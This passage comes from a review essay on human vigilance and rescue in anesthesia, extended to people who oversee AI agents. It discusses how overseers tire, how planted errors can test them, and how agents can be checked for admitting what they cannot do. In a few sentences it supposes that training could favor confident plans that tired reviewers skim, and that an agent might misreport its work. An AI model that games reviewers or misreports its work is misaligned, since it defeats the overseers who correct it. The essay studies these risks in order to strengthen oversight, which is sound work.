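The argument closest to Bainbridge's is about AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow a long, fast stream of actions, and approve many of them. According to the paper, people tire of approving and start to skim, and by handing over the work they stop practicing the judgment they need to check it.

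Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge did not consider. AI systems are often trained on human feedback. If developers count a tired person's quick approval as a sign of success, training may favor confident, easily skimmed plans, which people then examine even less. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a working system.

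This position paper draws on other people's studies. Some are about developers who supervise coding agents, and others are about people who use AI to do their own work. One study in the second group found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The second group is weak evidence about people who check an agent's work, because checking may preserve some of the skills that delegating does not. Experiments on people who supervise agents are a better test of the claim.

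Mitchell and colleagues also propose remedies, including breaks, regular work without AI, and having people record their own judgment before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether the overseer finds them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. But Parasuraman found that people whose computer was less consistent caught more of its failures, which is some reason to try planting errors anyway. A planted error is also much safer than a real one if someone removes it before it takes effect.

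### Replies from adaptation and better displays

Some reply that people will learn when to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions itself.

People learn from failures, and good automation provides few. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) refers to systems that fail once in 10 million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Someone who worked with such a system for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it fail. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that busy operators may also stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it, although its own experiment involved only a single task. Operators may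 therefore adapt to frequent, visible errors, but they are unlikely to adapt to rare failures unless they experience them in a simulator.

Better displays are a more promising answer. The Danish oximetry trial showed how much more a trained person notices with a new signal. But an oximeter measures the patient directly, while a screen that shows only what the automation has calculated may be wrong whenever the automation is. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer can work out the correct values to display, it could do the monitoring itself. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can increase unjustified trust. The most useful display for a rescuer probably gets its information from outside the supervised system.

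### When rarer failures outweigh worse rescues

Even if automation makes people worse at rescue, it may still make patients safer. The number of patients harmed is the number of failures multiplied by the share that nobody corrects in time, and automation can reduce the number of failures by more than it increases that share. In the 1992 experiment, the better computer handled 14 of every 16 malfunctions. Even if its supervisor missed the other two, a person working without it would have had to catch at least 15 to do better.

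Suppose, using invented figures, 100,000 operations produce 100 dangerous failures. Ninety are easy to correct, and rescue fails in 2% of them. The other ten are hard to correct, and rescue fails in 32% of them. New automation then prevents all the easy failures but none of the hard ones.

| | Failures | Share of rescues that fail | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 5% | 5.0 |
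| After, with the person's skill unchanged | 10 | 32% | 3.2 |
| After, with weaker skill | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| After, with no successful rescues | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |

In the second row, the share of failed rescues rises from 5% to 32% because only the hard cases are left, even though the person is as good as before. A falling success rate is therefore not enough to show that automation has weakened anyone's skill. If the person's skill does decline, the automation harms more patients than it saves only once more than half of the hard rescues fail.

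More generally, if automation makes failures ten times rarer, it reduces harm as long as the share of failed rescues rises less than tenfold. That share cannot exceed 100%, so if 5% of rescues fail at the start, automation that makes failures more than twenty times rarer reduces harm even if every rescue then fails. This assumes that the remaining failures are no more severe than before and that the count includes any new failures the automation causes.

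It would be a mistake to install the automation and assume that the supervisor can still rescue patients as reliably as before. A safety plan that applied the original 5% harm rate to the ten remaining failures would predict 0.5 patients harmed, but the table gives between 3.2 and 10. The plan would underestimate the harm by a factor of six to twenty, even when the automation was a clear improvement.

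The laboratory experiments can't show which row is closest to reality, because the experimenters chose how often the machine failed. Finding out would require failure counts and rescue rates from the same workplace before and after it introduced the automation.

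## The view that rescue depends on the team and the equipment

Defenders of monitoring and followers of Bainbridge mostly ask how well one person can watch a machine. Others think watching a machine is too much to ask of one person, but that rescue can still be reliable if the hospital prepares for it. Colleagues must be close enough to help and have rehearsed their roles. Written steps for each emergency must be within reach, and equipment should fall back to a safe state when it fails. The self-inflating bag beside the anesthesia machine is a simple example of this preparation, because it lets the professional ventilate the patient before working out what is wrong with the machine.

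Differences between hospitals give this view some support. According to NEJM Clinician, the largest source of variation in surgical death rates among hospitals is how well they manage life-threatening complications. This suggests that organization matters, but hospitals also differ in staff skill, and many of these complications start after the patient leaves the operating room.

### Crisis checklists in the simulator

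The Stanford group that produces a free emergency manual covering 25 critical events warns that, during a crisis, even well-trained clinicians often miss steps they know. A crisis checklist puts those steps on a card, usually with drug doses and other causes to consider. An emergency manual is a set of these cards.

The best-known test is *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, which Arriaga and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013. Seventeen operating room teams of anesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technicians, drawn from one academic and two community hospitals, handled 106 simulated crises. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Hoffman reports in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* that stand-ins played the surgeons because few real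 surgeons volunteered.

The scenarios included severe allergic reactions, air in the bloodstream, heavy bleeding followed by cardiac arrest, and malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to certain anesthetics. Three physicians scored whether each team carried out the critical steps.

Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% with the checklists. After adjustment for the hospital, the scenario, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team did better with the checklists. Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists for Surgical Crises* (2013) summarizes an earlier pilot by the same group, in which teams missed 24% of the steps from memory and 4% with checklists.

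This difference could matter a great deal in a crisis with several steps. If there were eight critical steps and misses were independent, a team working from memory would complete all eight about 12% of the time, and a team with a checklist about 61% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real misses probably cluster in the harder cases. Some misses were serious. Hoffman describes a delay of more than ten minutes in pacing a slow heart because the team had chosen a setting too weak to work.

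The trial measured how completely teams followed recommended steps in a simulator, not whether real patients survived. Because the teams expected emergencies, the trial is also weak evidence about whether a professional halfway through a routine case would notice the problem or think of opening a manual. Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) reports the researchers' caution that the benefit might not carry over to real operating rooms.

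Other simulation trials have mostly found that checklists reduce omissions. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a trial on a simulated surgical ward in which omissions fell from 33% to 10%. *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?* reports that Australian emergency teams with a handbook made 54% fewer errors. A 2023 systematic review of 13 randomized trials found that such aids reduced missed steps from 43.3% to 11%, but had no consistent effect on how soon treatment began.

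### When teams ignore the card or choose the wrong one

The benefit was smaller in a German trial of less experienced doctors. Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, assigned 80 teams to handle three simulated emergencies each, half of them with a folder of instructions adapted from Arriaga's checklists. Most participants were in the early years of specialist training, and most worked in internal medicine.

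Teams with the folder had a failure rate on critical steps 9 percentage points lower than teams without it, but they didn't use the folder in 41 of their 120 scenarios. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which teams used the right instructions, the failure rate was 43%, compared with 60% for teams without a folder. That comparison is less reliable, because teams that chose to open the folder may already have been better organized.

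In five scenarios, the team misread the heart rhythm and chose the wrong instructions. Sellmann and colleagues report that these teams did worse than teams with no folder, but their scoring rule automatically gave zero points for using the wrong instructions, so the result doesn't measure how much harm those instructions do. It does show that instructions for a specific emergency help only after someone has made roughly the right diagnosis, so they shorten T(act) more reliably than T(diagnose).

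### Emergency manuals in real operating rooms

The use of crisis checklists in real emergencies varies widely. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, surveyed the University of Chicago's anesthesia department before and after it introduced a set of crisis cards. The department put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anesthesia machine, posted large copies in a common area and gave lectures on using them. Staff reported using an aid in 12 of 180 critical events before this program and 15 of 155 after it, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

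Clinicians most often didn't use an aid because they already knew what to do or thought it wouldn't help. The program was best suited to improving access, and complaints that no aid was available fell from 50 to 17. But better access to the cards did little to change what people did in a crisis.

Not using a card was probably reasonable in some of these cases. Many of the events were episodes of low blood pressure or low oxygen, which anesthesia professionals treat often and for which the department had made no card. Still, the teams in Arriaga's trial missed nearly a quarter of the steps when working from memory, so a clinician's confidence isn't strong evidence that they will remember every step.

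Other surveys report much higher figures, but they count people who had used an emergency manual at least once, whereas the Chicago figure is a share of events. OpenAnesthesia reports that 45% of respondents at Stanford had used a manual in a real crisis within 15 months of its introduction. In a Chinese study of several hospitals, more than 70% had done so within six months.

The Chicago respondents described nearly two events each over three to six months, or roughly six in 15 months. Someone with a 7% chance of using a manual in each event would have about a one-in-three chance of using it at least once in six events. If Stanford's staff met crises equally often, using a manual in only about one crisis in ten would be enough to produce its 45%. The Chinese figure implies much more frequent use, unless respondents there faced many more crises.

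In interviews, 53 anesthesia professionals at two academic hospitals that had trained staff to use manuals reported that teams used one in crises involving 37 of 69 patients (54%). In 59% of these cases, the professionals described specific improvements, such as remembering to turn off the anesthetic during a cardiac arrest. Among the cases in which teams did not use a manual, the professionals recalled an omission or delay in 56% and said the crisis was too brief to use one in 31%.

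These are people's own accounts of what helped, and they don't compare patient outcomes. They make it plausible that training and local habits can raise use well above Chicago's level. But *Barriers to and facilitators of using cognitive aids in perioperative emergencies*, by Almoite-Eeles and Foran, describes use as still low even where aids are available. The benefit measured in a simulator is therefore an upper estimate for most hospitals, because aids can't prevent omissions when staff don't use them.

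### Training teams to manage a crisis

Someone also has to decide who reads the card aloud, who gives the drugs and who calls for blood. Crisis resource management is training in this kind of coordination. David Gaba and colleagues adapted it for anesthesia from airlines' training for cockpit crews. Its principles include knowing the environment, planning ahead, calling for help early, leading clearly and sharing out the work, according to *Improving Good Practices for Patient Safety in an Emergency Department*. Teams practice in a simulator and then discuss what happened.

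This could help at every stage of a rescue. A professional who calls for help early has more people available when treatment starts, and a second anesthesiologist may also question a wrong diagnosis. A leader who delegates some tasks has more attention left for the patient as a whole.

Researchers often use Kirkpatrick's model to sort evidence about training into four levels: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently at work and whether patients do better. *Transforming the delivery of care from "I" to "We"* assessed a children's emergency workshop on the first two levels. Among 39 students, nurses and residents, the average score for team communication rose from 3.2 before the workshop to 7.6 after it. People may do better the second time partly because the simulator is familiar, so a before-and-after comparison probably overstates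 the effect of the teaching.

Haffner, Mahling and colleagues (2017) used a stronger design, a randomized simulation study, in *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions*. Brief team training made participants more likely to recognize that someone's chest compressions weren't working. This is evidence that teamwork training can help people notice problems as well as respond to them.

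Evidence about patients is much weaker. *Review of Simulation in Pediatrics* reports that simulation could greatly improve safety and outcomes, but that studies had not yet clearly shown these benefits. As in the oximetry trials, the deaths that better rescue would prevent are too rare to study easily. Patient Safety Solutions notes that even aviation and nuclear power, which rely heavily on simulators, had no definitive proof that the exercises improve safety. The training probably helps teams, but its effect on deaths is unknown.

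### Testing the watcher with planted signals

An organization can also test whether its human monitors are still paying attention. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Screeners learn afterward that the image was a test, whether they flagged it or missed it.

Planted weapons can give a useful detection rate for each screener, which real weapons are too rare to provide. They should also improve detection somewhat, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and feedback gives screeners a chance to correct their habits. The effect on detection of real weapons is hard to measure because nobody knows how many get through unnoticed.

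A few tests reveal little about one screener. Someone who misses 10% of planted images still has a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row. The images also include only threats their designers thought of. A good score on obvious weapons may not predict success with an unfamiliar one, and it doesn't measure what the screener would do after finding something dangerous.

Anesthesia departments can't easily copy this method, because a false reading of low oxygen might lead the professional to treat a healthy patient. Planted failures therefore belong in the simulator, where people expect them. Planted errors suit AI agents better, because software can remove them before they cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when an overseer misses one, the organization should respond with a break, a change of duties or retraining. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarize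 a deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

### The same argument for AI agents

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a person in charge of an AI agent is not enough to make it safe. The person must know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before an error becomes serious. They think agent builders put too much weight on ways to step in, such as a pause button, which are little use to someone who can't tell when to use them.

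Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into three practices: auditing the work afterward, monitoring it live and steering the agent before it starts.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly, and its answer passed because that fly happened to be close to the group average. Only an audit of the steps revealed the mistake. Such audits can be laborious. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

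For live monitoring, they recommend a few well-chosen signals over a complete record. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right legs. The legs should move alternately, so if the plot shows otherwise, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is useful for much the same reason as a carbon dioxide wave, because it checks the work against a known fact about the animal. But it can look normal when the data are wrong. For example, if an agent mixes up two programming languages, one that numbers video frames from zero and another that starts at one, every label shifts by a frame while the plot still looks plausible.

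However, the laboratory's researchers examined the results after running the agents, rather than watching continuously. The plot therefore shows what a good live display might contain, but provides no evidence that a person would notice a warning and respond in time.

Steering includes limits on an agent's access to files, a budget for computing time and instructions about method. The laboratory's members disagreed about how much instruction to give. The agent may choose a bad method if it gets too little, but giving too much means the scientist has already done much of the work. Steering is most useful for failures that someone can anticipate, so it is a good complement to live monitoring but a poor replacement.

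Passi and Singh want builders to make it easy to trace each part of an agent's output back to the steps that produced it. They also recommend that organizations using agents decide in advance who can halt one, withdraw its passwords or make it redo the work, and give those people enough time and training. Assigning these roles in advance is similar to rehearsing roles before an operation. The fieldwork shows convincingly how errors can escape a quick check, but it doesn't measure how often they do or test whether the recommendations reduce them.

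### Safe ways to step in

Stopping is a safe default only if the work can wait. An anesthetized patient still needs oxygen when the ventilator fails, and drug-delivery machines also need a fallback mode. Pausing an AI agent is often harmless, but stopping it halfway through moving a database might leave the data unusable.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, recommends giving people more options than an emergency stop. A driver might pause a self-parking car while children walk past, take over the steering, or make the car keep farther from a tree. Each intervention is temporary, and the system signals when it has resumed control, so the driver can't forget to switch it back. These options make stepping in less disruptive, which should encourage people to do it earlier, but they don't help someone who hasn't noticed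 the problem.

### Remedies for the people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, offer the most detailed list of remedies. They recommend combining several from different groups.

| Type of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Ask what evidence would change the user's mind; require a check before a consequential action; let the user decide whether to see the AI's answer |
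| Better use of attention | Limit what the agent may do without approval; group related actions for review; leave checks that need no judgment to software |
| Monitoring of oversight | Plant errors; audit past decisions; look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training | Practice the work without AI; learn which errors to expect and how to recognize one's own fatigue |
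| Workload | Require breaks; rotate people between tasks; divide long jobs into shifts |
| Roles | Choose reviewers with the right expertise; keep them independent of people who benefit from approval; reward careful review |

Several of these, including breaks, rotation, independent reviewers and audits, don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the time. A tired person may not realize they need a break, but a schedule can require one. This is the main advantage of the team approach over asking people to be more careful.

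The list is mostly a plan for future work. Some remedies draw on research in other settings, and a few are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies together on people supervising agents. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers could become workplace surveillance, and that reviewers might learn to meet a target without reviewing any better. A reviewer whose manager tracks review time, for example, could leave the window open longer.

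### Cost, and help that arrives too late

Simulator time and spare staff cost far more than cards. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if people must review every action. An organization can save money by sharing one expert among many agents or operating rooms, but that expert may then face two emergencies at once. The case for spending more is strongest where failures do serious harm and are hard to reverse, and much weaker for an agent whose mistakes someone can undo the next day.

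Help also has to arrive within the rescue window. In the earlier example of a disconnected breathing circuit without an alarm, once the professional noticed the problem, only 38 seconds remained before saturation reached 90%. A colleague from another room would have to hear the call, arrive, understand the situation and act within that time. Help is much more useful in a longer crisis such as malignant hyperthermia, where the team has to prepare and give a drug, cool the patient and watch for complications.

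Even a planned team may not form in time. *Individualized Skill-Based Manikin Training Coupled with a Team Approach* describes delivery rooms in a low-resource setting where staff assembled a team before 71% of births. In the 31 births where they didn't, the known reasons included very fast deliveries, competing work on the wards, and residents whom nobody called or who didn't answer. A well-staffed operating department should do better, but it also has trouble assembling a team when several people are busy.

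Written instructions have a similar limit. In 30% of the events in which Chicago clinicians used an aid, they said they opened it only after the first critical steps. The first minute or two of a rescue therefore depends mainly on the person in the room and the equipment within reach. Teams and manuals can help most in longer crises.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views make different predictions on five points, which the evidence from anesthesia and from AI agents can test.

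| | Trained person with good monitors | Bainbridge's view | Team and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | One attentive person usually notices in time | Reliable automation makes the person slower to notice | One person will sometimes miss the signs, so others must help and the organization must test detection |
| Alarms | They give the person more time | The person may come to rely on them and miss what they don't catch | They work best when they lead to a rehearsed response |
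| Correct action | Training is enough for most emergencies | Lack of practice leads to slow or clumsy action | Even experts omit steps, but colleagues and checklists can recover many of them |
| Lasting skill | Qualified people retain the ability to step in | Skill fades as machines take over the work | Skill fades unless people practice regularly, for instance in a simulator |
| Transfer to AI | A competent overseer with clear information and a way to stop the system can prevent harm | Supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires | Oversight can work if builders and employers provide the tools, time and staff |

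## Do anesthesia professionals notice a problem in time?

Bainbridge drew on laboratory vigilance experiments when she claimed that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Defenders of monitoring expect a trained person beside a patient to do much better. Researchers have tested this during real operations by showing a false value on the monitor, or switching on a small light, and timing the response. This response latency is an estimate of T(notice).

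### The vigilance decrement in the laboratory

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the practical aim was to find the best length for an operator's shift. Mackworth's volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step.

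Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Accuracy usually stops falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop happens in the first 15.

The decrement tends to be larger when people must inspect events in quick succession. People also detect fewer signals when the signals are faint or brief, or appear at unpredictable times or places. They generally do better, and are more consistent, when listening than when looking. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

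Psychologists still disagree about what deteriorates during a long watch. A person might become less able to distinguish a signal from its background, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. The last explanation is hard to separate from the others using the usual statistics, because someone who looks away misses signals but also raises few false alarms.

Any decrement should be smaller in an operating room than in the clock test, partly because an abnormal oxygen saturation stays on the screen until someone corrects it, whereas Mackworth's signal disappeared at once. An anesthesia professional also moves between the patient, the drugs, the record and the monitors, while Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but watch the clock. The closest laboratory match may be a set of experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several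 hours. The National Academies report that these people showed little or no decrement, but missed signals throughout. An anesthesia professional could therefore miss problems throughout a long operation even if their attention doesn't decline.

### False values on a real monitor

In *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays* (1993), the anesthesiologist Robert Loeb tested eight residents (doctors training as specialists) while they gave anesthetics to real patients. The residents had to report when an artificial reading on the monitor changed from normal to abnormal. Loeb analyzed their responses to 439 abnormal values over 60 operations, each shown for up to five minutes.

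The residents took an average of 61 seconds to detect an abnormal value (standard deviation 61 seconds), and 56% of their detections came within 60 seconds. They never noticed 16% of the abnormal values. Loeb concluded that anesthesiologists usually detect abnormal values quickly, which fairly describes the typical response, but a patient's safety depends on the slow responses.

The average of 61 seconds must leave out the missed values, because counting each of them as five minutes would raise it to about 99 seconds. Even that is too low, because the residents would have taken longer than five minutes to notice these values, though nobody knows how much longer.

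In the earlier example of a disconnected breathing circuit, the patient's saturation reached 90% after 192 seconds, and the professional needed 25 seconds to find and close the gap, which left 167 seconds to notice the problem. Someone who relied only on a reading like Loeb's would notice too late in at least 16% of cases. This shows how little protection a number on a screen provides by itself. It is not an estimate of how often rescue fails, because a real disconnection normally gives other signs.

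The residents also missed too many values for their attention to have been steady. If they had been equally likely to notice a value in every second, and had taken about a minute on average, only about one value in 100 would have gone unnoticed after five minutes. Loeb found 16 in 100. The residents probably had periods when they hardly looked at the monitor, or looked without taking in the artificial reading.

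When a failure changes two readings on the same screen, a professional too busy to notice one will probably miss the other. If the professional had an independent 16% chance of missing each, both would go unnoticed less than 3% of the time, but the true rate is probably higher. A sound or a colleague's remark should help more than a second reading, because the professional can notice it without looking at the screen.

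### Noticing is worst when there is most to do

The residents responded more slowly and missed more values during induction, when they put the patient to sleep and placed the breathing tube, than later in the operation. They also took longer to respond with severely ill patients than with healthy ones. Sicker patients usually need more work, so a professional may have less attention for the monitor when a delay would be most dangerous.

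Loeb investigated the reason in a follow-up with ten residents and 73 operations. An observer recorded every look toward the monitors during three 15-minute periods, at the beginning, middle and end of the anesthetic. The residents were worse at detecting the abnormal value at the beginning and end than in the middle. During induction, they spent less time watching the monitors, and each look was shorter. They usually looked several times before they noticed the abnormal value.

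Loeb suggested that busy residents glance at the monitor for a particular reading rather than scan the whole display. Someone checking the blood pressure may therefore miss a change in another reading. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, a review of research on a new kind of display, reports that anesthesiologists typically look at the monitor for one or two seconds at a time. It also cites experiments in which people became worse at detecting unexpected changes, even those in plain view, as the monitor displayed more information. Adding a reading can help people notice one problem but make them slightly more likely to miss others.

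Teaching seems to have a similar effect to other extra work. In *Multiple Measures of Anesthesia Workload During Teaching and Nonteaching Cases*, Weinger, Reddy and Slagle (2004) timed responses to an alarm light during 24 anesthetics. In 12 of them, the anesthesiologist was teaching a new resident or a medical student. These teachers took significantly longer to respond at the beginning and end of the anesthetic, according to *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction*, a summary of the research.

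Many anesthesiologists give extra oxygen at the start and end of an anesthetic, which partly compensates for poor detection at these times. The oxygen gives them more time to rescue a patient who stops breathing, but no more time to treat a collapse in blood pressure.

### Reading during surgery

If boredom were the main cause of missed signals, professionals would respond most slowly in the quiet middle of an operation. Slagle and Weinger studied professionals who read during this time, which many people would consider the worst case.

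In *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care* (Slagle and Weinger, 2009), trained observers watched 172 operations at two San Diego teaching hospitals. They switched on a red light beside or above the monitors at random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes and timed how long the anesthesia professional took to acknowledge it. The professionals didn't know the researchers were interested in reading.

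The anesthesia professionals read in 60 of the 172 cases (35%). In those cases, they read only during the middle of the anesthetic, after induction and before the patient began to wake up, and for about a quarter of that period. Slagle and Weinger compared the reading periods with the rest of the same cases and with 78 similar cases in which nobody read.

| | Mean response to the light | Standard deviation | Longest response | Self-rated workload (scale of 6 to 20) |
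|---|---|---|---|---|
| While reading | 27.9 s | 38.1 s | 207 s | 7.9 |
| Same cases, not reading | 29.4 s | 44.3 s | 506 s | 8.9 |
| Cases without reading | 26.5 s | 39.9 s | 433 s | 9.0 |

Professionals responded about as fast when they had the least work and were reading as when they were busier and not reading, and the small differences in response time were not statistically significant. This counts against the simple idea that quiet periods make people inattentive and that reading makes them even less attentive.

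A possible reason, based on the observers' records, is that the professionals watched the monitors almost as much while reading (14.6% of their time) as during the rest of the same cases (15.3%). Reading mainly took time from manual tasks, conversation and record-keeping. They also kept switching between reading and other tasks.

Reading may even have helped some of them stay alert. In an earlier survey by Weinger, almost 90% of the 57 anesthesia professionals who responded admitted to occasional "extreme" boredom, and reading was their most common remedy. But the 2009 study can't show that reading improves vigilance, because the professionals chose when to read, presumably when the patient was stable and they felt able to divide their attention. A hospital that assigned people to read at random times might get a worse result.

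What anesthesia professionals read may also matter. Most of the material appeared to be clinical, and the observations ended in 2002, before smartphones. Slagle and Weinger note that a novel might hold someone's attention more than a medical journal. The same is probably true of a phone. The American Society of Anesthesiologists advises its members to defer social media, personal email and other nonessential online activity.

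Interruptions that anesthesia professionals can't control may be a bigger problem than distractions they choose. APSF's *Distractions in the anesthesia work environment* describes observations that Slagle presented at a meeting before publication. Outside distractions were more often related to unplanned events than personal or educational ones were. Professionals can stop reading a journal when a patient's blood pressure falls, but they have less control over when a surgeon interrupts or the phone rings.

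### Whether attention declines over a long operation

Neither Loeb nor Slagle and Weinger followed detection minute by minute through a long, quiet operation. Loeb's residents did better in the middle than at the beginning, the opposite of what we would expect if their attention declined over time, but the change in workload could have hidden a gradual decline. The best evidence on skilled people doing repetitive work comes from another part of medicine.

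*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. When they examined 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours, their rate of cancer detection did not measurably change. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th. The experts apparently came to demand more evidence before recalling someone, but did not become worse at recognizing cancer.

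Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real workplaces, although hundreds of publications discuss it. One wartime report found a decrement in radar operators, but a later radar study and a study of airport baggage screeners did not. A Norwegian study of breast screening found a small fall in detected cancers, but the mammograms that experts examined early may have differed from those they examined late.

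A half-hour limit on human attention therefore does not always hold. But a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides, whereas an anesthetized patient can deteriorate at any moment. The English results are better evidence that experts can sustain their performance when they control the pace than that people can stay alert for hours while waiting for something to happen.

### Fatigue

Lack of sleep has a more consistent effect than a long period of monitoring. *The effect of fatigue on the performance of a simulated anesthetic monitoring task* (Denisco, Drummond and Gravenstein, 1987) tested 21 residents after a night off and after 24 hours on duty. The residents watched half-hour videos of a monitor and gas flow gauges while a second screen played a lecture as a distraction. Heart rate and blood pressure sometimes drifted out of the normal range over 90 seconds, and the residents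 wrote down when they noticed. They earned five points for noticing a change within ten seconds and lost one point for each additional ten seconds.

The average score was 65.9 when the residents were rested and 57.2 when they were tired, a drop of about 13%. The residents knew that the experiment was about fatigue, and some may have wanted to show that night duty harms performance. The researchers also had to discard eight of the 42 tests. The result is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

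Medical Xpress' *Anesthesiologist reaction time increased after night call* (2016) describes a later experiment in which 23 anesthesiologists reacted more slowly after a 17-hour night on call than after a regular day. Such tests usually measure reactions that take a fraction of a second, so the slowing would use up very little of the time available for a rescue. The greater danger is that a tired person will occasionally fail to notice something for a minute or more.

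APSF (2005) reports that sleep-deprived people are largely unaware of how impaired they are, and that many anesthesia professionals have a sleep debt before they start a night on call. This strengthens the case for scheduled breaks.

### Noticing by ear

A pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as oxygen saturation falls, so a professional looking elsewhere may hear a problem before seeing it on the monitor.

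In *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* (2019), Riveros Perez, Jimenez and colleagues played recordings of these beeps to 60 anesthesia professionals and asked them to estimate the heart rate and saturation. When both were steady and the participants had only the sound to go on, their heart rate estimates were off by about 6 or 7 beats a minute on average. When the heart rate rose by 5 beats a minute every three seconds, the average error was about 22, and most errors were underestimates. When heart rate and saturation fell together, the saturation estimates were off by nearly 4 percentage points on average. Seeing the waveforms without numbers did not noticeably improve estimates of changing values.

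These errors are less serious than they look. Hearing the pitch fall is enough reason to look at the screen, and a professional doesn't need to know from the sound whether the saturation is 91% or 87% to rescue a patient. Earlier research that Riveros Perez and colleagues cite also suggests that clinicians can hear the direction of a change better than its size. However, the participants sat in a quiet room with nothing else to do, so the experiment can't show how often a busy professional would notice the change.

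Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, came closer to answering that question. Twenty anesthetists in Hong Kong took over the anesthesia for 45 minutes of a simulated leg amputation. One of their tasks was to report the sound of the surgeon's suction tube, which can be a sign of bleeding. They detected only 56.7% of the sounds, even though the researchers had trained them beforehand in how to respond.

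Half of the anesthetists kept the patient's record by hand, while a computer filled in the vital signs for the others. The two groups detected exactly the same share of the sounds, although followers of Bainbridge might expect people to notice less when they no longer read and write down each value. The group with automated records also reported a lower workload. But with only ten people in each group and large differences between individuals, the true difference in detection could be as much as 30 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that automating the record is harmless.

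### How well the tests represent real emergencies

Professionals have no clinical reason to care about an artificial number. A resident might sensibly ignore it while placing a breathing tube, or notice it and report it later. Loeb (1995), in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*, responded to this criticism by comparing two tasks with ten residents. In one, they watched a meaningless number and responded when it changed to 10. In the other, they watched the patient's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, and responded when it showed 444, an impossible value.

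Residents' response times to the meaningless number were related to how much they watched the monitor, while their response times to the false blood pressure were related to how busy they felt. Loeb took this to mean that a clinically relevant signal may be a better test of vigilance. The blood pressure result also makes it harder to dismiss the effect of workload by saying that residents were reluctant to report a number that didn't matter. But even a reading of 444 is a poor imitation of a slow fall in a patient's blood pressure, because the residents knew in advance exactly what to look for.

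Slagle and Weinger's light has similar weaknesses. They acknowledge that professionals can deliberately ignore it, and that the response may not predict what someone would do in a real emergency. A light is also more conspicuous than a changed number, which may be why the average response was about half as long as in Loeb's first experiment. (Alarms exploit the same advantage.)

Some features of these tests probably make professionals look more vigilant than they are. An observer was in the room. Signals also came every few minutes, whereas a professional might wait months for a real disconnection that no alarm detects. Laboratory volunteers detect more signals when signals are frequent, and each test may also have broken up the monotony, much as Mackworth's telephone call did.

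Other features of the studies may instead make professionals look worse at noticing problems than they are. A real emergency usually affects several readings, and often the patient's appearance, so a person who misses one sign may notice another. In addition, most participants were residents, although Slagle and Weinger found similar results among the more experienced professionals in their study.

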